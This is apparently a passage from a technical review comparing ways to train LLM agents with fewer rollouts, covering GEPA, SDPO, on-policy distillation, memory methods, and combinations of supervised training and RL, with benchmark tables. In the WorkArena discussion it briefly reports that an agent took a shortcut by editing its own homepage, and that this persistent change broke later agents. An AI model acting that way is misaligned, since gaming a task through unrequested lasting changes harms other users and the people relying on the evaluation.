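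This decline did not occur over Gou and colleagues' five cycles, but their agent practised and was tested on the same six games every time, so notes about one game remained useful. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, faced new questions.

None of these other studies repeats Gou and colleagues' comparison with PPO or GRPO. Related methods that add a teacher's corrections to RL are also rarely tested independently. According to *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), a new preprint on such methods appears about every two days, but few of these preprints compare the methods with one another.

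### When an agent gets only one verdict

Experience Distillation needs several attempts at the same task, with feedback after each. In the legal analysis example, a lawyer would have to read about eight drafts at the rate used in the games, or 53 at the rate used for software. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers assistants whose users judge one result and then move on.

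When the computer is idle, the agent returns to a saved copy of the user's files and attempts the task again. It writes a scoring guide based on the user's one verdict, grades its new attempts with it, and trains on those grades with GRPO. On office work and AI research tasks, this improved two small models more than RL on the single judged rollout did, and more than RL with the same amount of computation did. Another model played the user and returned both a score and written comments. The method uses more environment samples so that it needs fewer human judgements, which makes sense for editing a spreadsheet but would not help when each attempt requires synthesising a new material.

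## Learning from written feedback instead of a single reward

GRPO discards most of the information in an error message, but a language model can read the whole message. Several methods use this ability to learn more from each rollout. Some write lessons into the agent's prompt or a store of notes without changing its weights. Others use the text to decide how to change the weights.

### Rewriting the prompt: GEPA

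*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a language model system by rewriting its prompts. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on three training tasks, and collects the model's outputs, the scores and any text from the checker. A reflection model uses this material to look for the cause of each failure and write a new version of the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and runs it on the whole validation set.

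One of the systems answers questions that require several Wikipedia articles. Its original prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The rewritten prompt explains that the first article often covers only one of the things the question asks about. For example, if the first article's summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

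A search that always rewrites the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt is at least as good on every task and better on some. It then picks a prompt to rewrite with probability proportional to the number of tasks it leads on, so a prompt that leads on 20 tasks is picked a third as often as one that leads on 60. Over four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best prompt.

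The table compares GEPA with GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
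| IFBench (following exact output rules) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on average and used 3.4 to 13 times fewer rollouts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO ended below the untrained system on that task, so this ratio is relative to a training run that didn't improve the system.

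The rollout counts otherwise understate GEPA's advantage. GEPA's counts include validation, which takes up most of its budget, and it needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts are all for training and exclude the validation it ran every 20 steps, which would add 7,500 rollouts on a task with 300 validation examples. GEPA's extra computation is small, since it called the reflection model only 17 to 90 times per task.

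Agrawal and colleagues did some tuning of the GRPO baseline, trying several learning rates and two other settings by hand. They found a similar gap on HoVer when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. But GRPO had at most 150 training examples per task, and its gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts suggests that it was barely learning.

GEPA's lead over GRPO also depends on how much information the feedback contains. GEPA won by 19 points on HotpotQA and 14 on HoVer, where its feedback named the articles that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only the score. On PUPA, where the feedback split the score into quality and privacy, GEPA led by 5 points. Feedback on mathematics problems can include little beyond the correct answer, and GEPA roughly tied with GRPO on LiveBench-Math and lost on AIME. None of these systems is a full agent, because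 each follows a fixed sequence of model calls and searches.

A prompt can store facts, rules and warnings, but it can't make a model much better at steps the model already understands and still often gets wrong. That may be why GRPO gained more than GEPA on AIME (10.7 points against 4.7), although the difference is only nine answers out of 150. A prompt also holds much less information than an adapter. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, 1,000 tokens hold about 3,000 bits, while the smallest adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model holds about 6 million. The model also has to process the prompt every time it runs. But a prompt written for one model can help another. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 it reached with prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

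RL can also use written feedback directly. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to write prompts for a larger, frozen one. The small model's input included earlier prompts, their scores and written critiques of the failures. The critiques made training converge up to 2.4 times faster but raised final scores only modestly. The trained prompt writer beat GEPA by 12 points on a bracket-matching task and by 23 on logic puzzles, though each test had fewer than 50 examples. The logic-puzzle run did not use the stored critiques, so its lead over GEPA came from RL alone.

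### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher corrects each token. Gou and colleagues used a copy of the student with experience in its input as the teacher, while Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* used a stronger model. A 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 corrections, and the method needs no checker.

Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 for RL. That is a tenfold reduction, not the thirtyfold in the headline. A blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), puts the gain at 50 to 100 times. The tenfold figure is the safest because it comes with GPU-hours for both methods. It measures computation on single-answer mathematics, so it does not show how many environment samples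 an agent would need.

The comparison also assumes the teacher already exists. If a developer has to train the teacher with RL first, distillation saves computation only on later models. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if its way of reasoning is compatible with the student's and it has abilities the student lacks. On-policy distillation is therefore a good way to make a small model resemble a large one, but a developer can't use it to improve their best model without a better teacher.

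Training agents this way adds two problems. It only works if the student sometimes writes the actions the teacher would recommend, which is probably why it failed on Gou and colleagues' text games. *On Policy Distillation* also warns that the token-by-token signal is brittle on long tasks.

### The model as its own teacher

A model often does better on a problem after reading an error message about its first attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this improvement in place of a stronger teacher. Their method is called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$. The same model then reads the question and the feedback together, and recomputes the probability of each token in the answer it has already written. Training minimises

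$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\operatorname{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The first distribution belongs to the student, which has not seen the feedback, and the second to the teacher, which has. The stopgrad operator blocks changes through the teacher's side. Without it, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

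The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which each token has its own advantage:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is that the list should not include n. After reading the feedback, the model gives the `+ 1` a much lower probability. If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the advantage would be $\ln(0.1/0.9)=-2.2$, while tokens whose probability did not change would get 0. GRPO would instead give every token in the answer the same penalty. The full method computes advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, not only the one the model wrote.

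The main test used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with feedback such as the error type, the line number and the input that caused the failure. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised it to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. Hübotter and colleagues added several recent improvements to GRPO and tuned its settings, so this baseline is stronger than most. The teacher adds little computation because it only processes existing text.

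However, the models were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests for training and all of them for the final score. As with Gou and colleagues' software tasks, the result shows how efficiently a model learns from practising particular problems. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without such practice, so the comparison with it is uninformative.

The teacher saw error messages and, if another attempt in the group had succeeded, that solution as well. After 60 training steps, SDPO scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone gave about the same score as GRPO, and the large gain came from combining them with solutions the model had found itself.

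Without error messages, SDPO had only a small advantage over GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues compared them on five sets of science and tool-use questions, testing two models on each and using only successful solutions as feedback. SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. More than two thirds of that difference comes from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry questions with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, and GRPO scored higher in three.

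SDPO also needs a model that is good at using feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its advantage grew with model size. The teacher must also change slowly, because training eventually diverged when the teacher was the current model. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful answers scored 42.7% and needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO. Gou and colleagues found the opposite on text games. Coverage may again explain the difference, since the programming student already solved more than a quarter of its problems.

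Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, an error message can change the model before its first success. The most promising result for exploration comes from nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for adding earlier feedback to the model's input. SDPO solved one of the nine problems after 321 attempts, while neither alternative solved it. Hübotter and colleagues kept only problems that at least one method solved, and they leave multi-turn agents to future work.

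### Lessons that go out of date: Complementary RL

An agent can also consult written lessons while RL trains it, but lessons from early in training may no longer suit it later. *Complementary RL* (Muhtar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in MiniHack Room, a small dungeon where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps and monsters. A fixed set of lessons from earlier rollouts made the agent learn faster at first, but the benefit faded as the agent improved. Having an untrained second model write new lessons during training barely helped. When one agent trained on three kinds of task at once, its average score was 0.59 with such lessons and 0.75 without any.

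Complementary RL trains the second model too. After each rollout, this 4-billion-parameter model reads the whole record and can add a lesson, revise the one the agent used, or do nothing. Later rollouts retrieve relevant lessons from the store. A lesson gets +1 when a rollout that used it succeeds and −1 when it fails. The average of these scores is the model's reward for writing the lesson, so the same rollouts train both models.

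Only half the rollouts in each GRPO group receive a lesson, because agents that always had one came to depend on it. Each half also needs its own mean reward as a baseline. Suppose three of four rollouts with a lesson succeed, but only one of four without. The mean of all eight is 0.5, so every success would count as 0.5 above average. With separate means, a success without a lesson counts as 0.75 above average, and a success with one counts as 0.25. Training collapsed when Muhtar and colleagues used a single mean for both halves.

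On the three kinds of task, the trained agent scored 0.82 with lessons and 0.78 without them, so some of what the lessons taught had moved into its weights. The gain on bug repair was 3 points. The agent needed 1.5 times fewer actions per task in MiniHack Room and half as many in ALFWorld, but more on bug repair.

These are savings within a rollout. The paper does not give a ratio of rollouts between the new method and plain GRPO. The GRPO baseline used the new method's settings, with no tuning of its own. Retrieving lessons did not noticeably delay the rollouts, but the second model still needs GPUs to write the lessons and to train. In another experiment, the agent also learned to reproduce successful rollouts with the lessons removed. This helped at first, but then performance collapsed.

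### How well models learn with frozen weights

All these methods rely on a model's ability to read a record of what happened and choose better actions next time. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability on 20 new text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not, so knowledge from pre-training can mislead the agent. Each agent played a game five times, or ten times for the five hardest games, and could use its earlier attempts. Learning gain is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three.

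The table shows seven of the eleven models, all running in the coding harness OpenCode.

| Model | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The gains come from experience, since Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points when its memory was erased after every attempt. A gain of 20 points in five to ten attempts is far more than RL could achieve with so few rollouts, although the benchmark does not include an RL run. The large difference between GPT-5 Mini and the strongest models fits Hübotter and colleagues' finding that small models benefit less from feedback.

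The harness, the program around the model, also matters. Claude Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code, which the model's developer makes. Comparisons of learning methods can therefore be misleading if the harnesses differ.

It is less clear whether an agent should keep its full records or condense them into lessons. Li and colleagues gave models the complete text of earlier attempts and compared this with several memory methods. Reflexion writes lessons after each attempt, ReasoningBank stores short reasoning strategies, and EvoTest rewrites a guiding prompt. With Kimi K3, full records averaged 48.0, level with EvoTest and well above Reflexion (40.4) and ReasoningBank (40.1). With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest scored 51.3, Reflexion 48.8 and full records 48.2. The paper emphasises the advantage of full records, but that advantage depends on the model.

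Condensing feedback can turn a single failure into a false rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. GEPA faces the same risk because it writes rules from three tasks at a time, although its validation set can expose some bad rules. Keeping full records avoids this problem, but the records eventually fill the model's input. In Hübotter and colleagues' test on hard programming problems, the input filled up after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts.

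Memory can help a great deal on more familiar tasks. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with frozen weights on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 58.2% without stored experience and 59.7% with ReasoningBank. MemRL, which uses task results to learn which stored records are worth retrieving, raised the average to 80.8%. The paper's own method reached 85.3% by also scoring how each rollout went, including its length, invalid actions, loops and the point of the first error. The paper compared only memory methods, so it does not show how many fewer rollouts they would need than RL.

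Lessons are less useful if they record what worked but not why. In half of Li and colleagues' games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. They compared these games with versions in which nothing changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt in the unchanging versions and 3.5 in the changing ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 and 2.2. Agents that learned slowly sometimes kept choosing the menu position that had worked before, even though the menu had changed.

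## Supervised and reinforcement learning combined: experiments on web, tool and household tasks

An explanation of why an action worked can also serve as a training target. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent learned from a website's error messages, use such explanations in one of the two methods in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. Both methods start from expert demonstrations and train without a reward. Unlike plain imitation, they also use the results of actions the expert did not take.

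### Trying other actions at the expert's states

A demonstration is a list of situations with the expert's action in each. In each situation $s_i$, the trainer also executes several other actions $a_i^j$ and records the resulting states $s_i^j$. In one customer-service task, the expert looks up a customer with the function `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The agent proposed `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, and the environment returned a message that no such action existed.

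The first method is state prediction, which Zhang's team calls implicit world modelling. For one pass through the data, the model learns to predict each resulting state, including the one that followed the expert's action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j)$$

It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The total number of updates is the same as for plain imitation.

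In the second method, self-reflection, the model reads the expert's action, a few alternatives and the state that each produced. It then writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. In an example from WebShop, the customer wants to spend at most $20, the expert clicks a blue shirt for $15, and the alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation gives the price limit as the reason. Training raises the probability of the explanation and the expert's action together:

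$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reflect}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(c_i^j,a_i\mid s_i)$$

The model sees only the situation when it trains on this target, so it has to learn to bring up the price limit unprompted.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in all eight environments, except that the SearchQA row measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | State prediction | Self-reflection |
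|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool calls) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing search) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
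| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat imitation in every environment with the two smaller models. Some of the gains amount to only a few tasks. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 128 episodes, in which 5.4 points would be seven episodes. The TravelPlanner result is much firmer, because self-reflection raised the number of acceptable plans from 31 to 58 out of 180.

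Two further tests on WebShop and ALFWorld indicate that the environment's responses matter and that extra text alone does not help. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, WebShop success fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training the model to prefer the expert's action over each alternative, without using the resulting states, gave 53.1% success, but the training soon collapsed.

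### Fewer demonstrations, more environment steps

Early experience with an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations beat imitation learning with all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half the demonstrations to do so. The full WebShop set has 1,571 human shopping sessions, so an eighth is about 196. Zhang's team executed about 107,000 alternative actions for the full set. If an eighth of the sessions needed an eighth of those actions, about 13,000 extra steps replaced nearly 1,400 human sessions. That is worthwhile in a simulated shop, but not where each step is slow or irreversible. The team ran this test in only two of the eight environments.

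The ALFWorld experiment used 21,031 expert situations with eight alternative actions each, or about 168,000 extra steps, equivalent to about 3,400 rollouts of 50 steps. The trainer must also be able to return to each expert situation, as in methods that restart agents partway through a task. The state-prediction data for ALFWorld came from random choices among the permitted actions, so "the agent's own experience" describes it only loosely.

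The training needs no reward, but rewards helped produce some of the demonstrations. For Tau-Bench, a stronger model attempted each task four times, and the team kept only attempts that earned the maximum score. For SearchQA, the demonstrations came from Search-R1, a model trained with RL to search, and the team kept only those that ended in the right answer.

### Reinforcement learning from each starting point

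Zhang's team then ran GRPO from each trained model, with the same settings and number of steps. The table again shows Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training before RL | ALFWorld, before RL | ALFWorld, after RL | WebShop, before RL | WebShop, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Imitation | 80.5 | 93.8 | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| State prediction | 85.9 | 97.7 | 58.6 | 91.4 |
| Self-reflection | 85.2 | 98.5 | 58.2 | 89.8 |

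On WebShop, the untrained model never succeeded and RL barely improved it, but RL after imitation added 33 points. On SearchQA, RL after supervised training added only 2 to 3 points. The comparison holds the amount of RL fixed, so it doesn't show how many more rollouts the imitation-trained agent would need to catch up.

The reported results for RL without prior training may be too low. For Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, Zhang's team lists 77.6%, the same figure that Du's team had borrowed. Ye's own GRPO run on that model scored higher than the 91.4% that Zhang's team got from imitation followed by RL. Careful RL may therefore close much of the gap on ALFWorld.

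### Splitting a fixed compute budget

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), from ServiceNow Research and several Canadian universities, studies how much of a compute budget should go to supervised training before RL starts. A teacher model with 70 billion parameters attempted web tasks, and a student model with 8 billion trained on the successful attempts. At regular intervals during this training, the researchers copied the student and trained the copy further with the RL algorithm GRPO. They measured the compute for both stages in arithmetic operations and included the teacher's failed attempts.

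The study used two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ has small single-page tasks that take 2 to 5 steps, and WorkArena has office tasks that take 3 to 10. The researchers tested agents on new versions of the training tasks and on entirely new tasks.

| Llama agent | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
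| RL only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Supervised only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Supervised, then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

On new MiniWoB++ tasks, supervised training alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations). Training that switched to RL early reached the same score after about 6 exaFLOPs. Switching after a short period of supervised training gave better results than switching immediately or near the end.

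Much of the saving comes from using the large teacher less. The study's formula counts training on a token as four times the work of running the same model on it. The teacher is nearly nine times the student's size, so generating a demonstration token takes about nine times the work of running the student on a token, and training the student on it takes four times. About two thirds of the supervised computation therefore goes to the teacher. The student's rollouts need less computation but more use of the environment, which the study does not count. The saving in GPU time may also differ from the saving in operations, because GPUs generate text slowly.

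Single runs were too noisy to compare, so the researchers trained 1,370 configurations that varied ten settings, resampled the results 1,000 times, and counted how often each setting produced the best run. The best settings depended on how much supervised training came first. A curriculum and written error messages helped an untrained student, but not one that had already learned from the teacher. The reported RL scores are averages of the best two of ten runs, chosen to match a supervised run from the top tenth, so a typical run would score lower. Even with this selection, RL gained 2.4 points on new WorkArena tasks, and each score has a standard error of 2.0.

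RL could not supply skills that neither model had. On WorkArena, 14 of the 33 tasks stayed completely unsolved. The agents also found shortcuts. One edited its own homepage to add a link to an order form, and the change persisted, causing later agents to fail.

### Copying successes against a policy gradient

Supervised training on a teacher's text differs from RL in who wrote the text and how the loss uses it. Training an agent to imitate its own successful rollouts differs from RL only in the loss. The web-agent study used this self-imitation for its Qwen models because it was more stable than GRPO, although its results table labels the rows "RL". After supervised training on the teacher's text, self-imitation raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.0% to 65.0% on new versions of MiniWoB++ tasks. GRPO raised the Llama student's score by 12 points, but the comparison is loose because the models differ.

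*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. Its environment, AppWorld, simulates nine consumer apps with 457 functions. In one task, the agent must pay friends for a trip by finding their text messages, working out the amounts and sending the payments. All the trained agents started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and RL used only 72 training tasks. The first score column covers AppWorld's standard test, and the second covers a harder test that includes apps the agents never saw in training.

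| Training | Source of the text | Loss | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Written solutions | AppWorld's own programs | Imitation | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| One round of successes | Untrained agent | Imitation | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Expert iteration | Current agent | Imitation | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | Current agent | Policy gradient | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| LOOP | Current agent | Policy gradient | 71.3 | 45.7 |

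Expert iteration alternates between collecting rollouts and imitating the successful ones. In the experiments, it collected as many rollouts per round as RL. Chen's team cites earlier work including Havrilla et al. (2024), who used this loop on reasoning problems, and Carta et al. (2023), who trained text-game agents with RL.

Collecting fresh rollouts in every round raised the score on the standard test by about 10 points. Replacing imitation with GRPO then added nothing on that test but 7 points on the harder one. Fresh rollouts therefore explain much of RL's advantage, which agrees with *DeepSeekMath*'s result on single-answer mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because RL received partial credit for each test passed, while expert iteration kept only perfect rollouts and so used less information.

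The low score for written solutions is weak evidence about supervised training in general, because the programs in AppWorld rely on facts that an agent would have to look up, such as the contents of a text message. An agent that copies these programs learns to skip the lookup.

### The case for reinforcement learning

LOOP, the best method in the table, is PPO without a critic. It compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others on the same task:

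$$A_k=R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}R_i$$

Unlike GRPO, LOOP does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose five of six rollouts pass nine tests out of ten and the sixth passes all ten. LOOP gives the sixth an advantage of 0.1, while GRPO gives it 2.24, the same as it would give a single success when the other five rollouts fail every test. Chen's team found that adding this division lowered LOOP's score by 9 points. LOOP also reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates.

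The agent learned without demonstrations. After training, it read the apps' documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. It also stopped assuming facts it could check, such as that the user's roommates were their friends on a payment app. In 100 attempts at one task, the trained agent succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of calls. Chen and colleagues think this variety is why the agent did not overfit to the 72 training tasks.

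RL used up to 240 rollouts per iteration for about 90 iterations, or roughly 21,600 in total and 300 per task. The best run reached 71.3%, and the average over three runs was 66.4%, compared with 58.0% for GRPO. Expert iteration overfitted more than RL, but it stayed stable when trained on rollouts from older weights, which often made RL diverge.

A broader argument for RL is that it may generalise better than supervised learning. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), models trained with outcome rewards handled unseen rules and visual variants in arithmetic and navigation tasks better than supervised models did. RL may therefore be worth extra samples when an agent must handle tasks that differ from its training tasks.

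### Forgetting after each kind of training

Cheng's team tested how far this advantage extends. They trained two models on mathematics, either with RL or by supervised training on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B, and measured them on 18 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are single-answer tests, and no model acted as an agent. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: start | Supervised | RL | Gemma-3-12B: start | Supervised | RL |
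|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

Both kinds of training caused forgetting, and supervised training caused more. Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, supervised training lowered Qwen's scores on 10 and Gemma's on all 14. RL lowered Qwen's scores on 6 and Gemma's on 10, usually by much less. But supervised training also taught Qwen far more mathematics. Some of the supervised model's losses may come from answering in the wrong format, since it scored exactly 0 on one science benchmark but improved on GPQA-Diamond, which also tests science.

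Cheng's team explains the pattern with the model of strategy choice that it also applied to scaling curves. Suppose a model tries cases on half of all problems, uses algebra on 30% and geometry on 20%, and only the first two strategies solve the training problems. After long RL, the model drops geometry and keeps its relative preference between the other two, trying cases 62.5% of the time and using algebra 37.5%. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use algebra leaves algebra as the only strategy. On a similar new problem that can be solved only by trying cases, the RL-trained model tries cases 62.5% of the time and the supervised one never does. If the new problem needs geometry, both fail. Supervised training does less damage when the teacher's strategies resemble the student's, which would explain why Qwen forgot less than Gemma when both copied a Qwen teacher.

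*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to on-policy data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that paper's reasoning in terms of KL divergence. Supervised training follows forward KL, which forces the model towards whatever the teacher wrote, while RL follows reverse KL, which lets the model improve by favouring good answers it already gives. In one experiment, supervised training on GRPO's outputs gained slightly less than GRPO and caused only slightly more forgetting, so the choice of text again mattered more than the loss.

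Both explanations fit that experiment, because GRPO's outputs contain every strategy that worked. They differ on how safe RL is. The on-policy account suggests that RL stays close to what the model could already do, while the strategy account implies that RL can eliminate any strategy that the training problems don't reward. RL's losses on 10 of Gemma's 14 benchmarks support the strategy account. Cheng's team also found that RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, while Chen's team found great variety after RL. The two studies counted different things, since many sequences of app calls can carry out one strategy, and Chen's team sorted its varied rollouts into four strategies.

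None of the agent experiments above measured whether training on websites or apps damaged unrelated skills.

### What each order of training buys

RL alone needs no expert data, but it usually works only when the agent already succeeds sometimes. The AppWorld agent started with a 39% success rate on the standard test and improved greatly. The WorkArena student started at 8% and the WebShop agent at 0%, and RL barely improved either. The starting rate is an imperfect predictor, since a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld went from 8.6% to 78.9% with RL alone.

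Supervised training alone needs no rollouts from the student, but the teacher's performance tends to limit the student's. Adding RL afterwards took the MiniWoB++ student slightly past its teacher, and gave the largest gain on WebShop. Supervised training can damage a model it doesn't suit, as fine-tuning did in Deng's mathematics experiment. Early experience before RL takes many extra environment steps, and gives either a higher final score or the same score from fewer demonstrations.

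A trainer can also choose between the two methods for each problem. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses RL when at least one rollout earns a reward and trains on an expert demonstration when all of them fail, since GRPO learns nothing in that case. On single-answer mathematics, it beat plain RL in 24 of 35 comparisons and lost in 10. On questions about tables, it scored 18.5%, against 30.0% for RL and 38.6% for supervised training followed by RL. Jiang and colleagues describe another hybrid that applies the supervised loss to the opening of an expert's answer and the RL loss to the model's own continuation.

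An agent trained with RL can also supply demonstrations for supervised training of other agents. In the SearchQA experiment, 2,082 demonstrations came from Search-R1, which had been trained with RL. Qwen2.5-7B trained only to imitate them scored an average of 44.8 across four sets of questions, compared with 48.0 for RL from the untrained model. The imitating model needed no rollouts of its own, so the number of RL rollouts per model falls with each additional model trained on the demonstrations.
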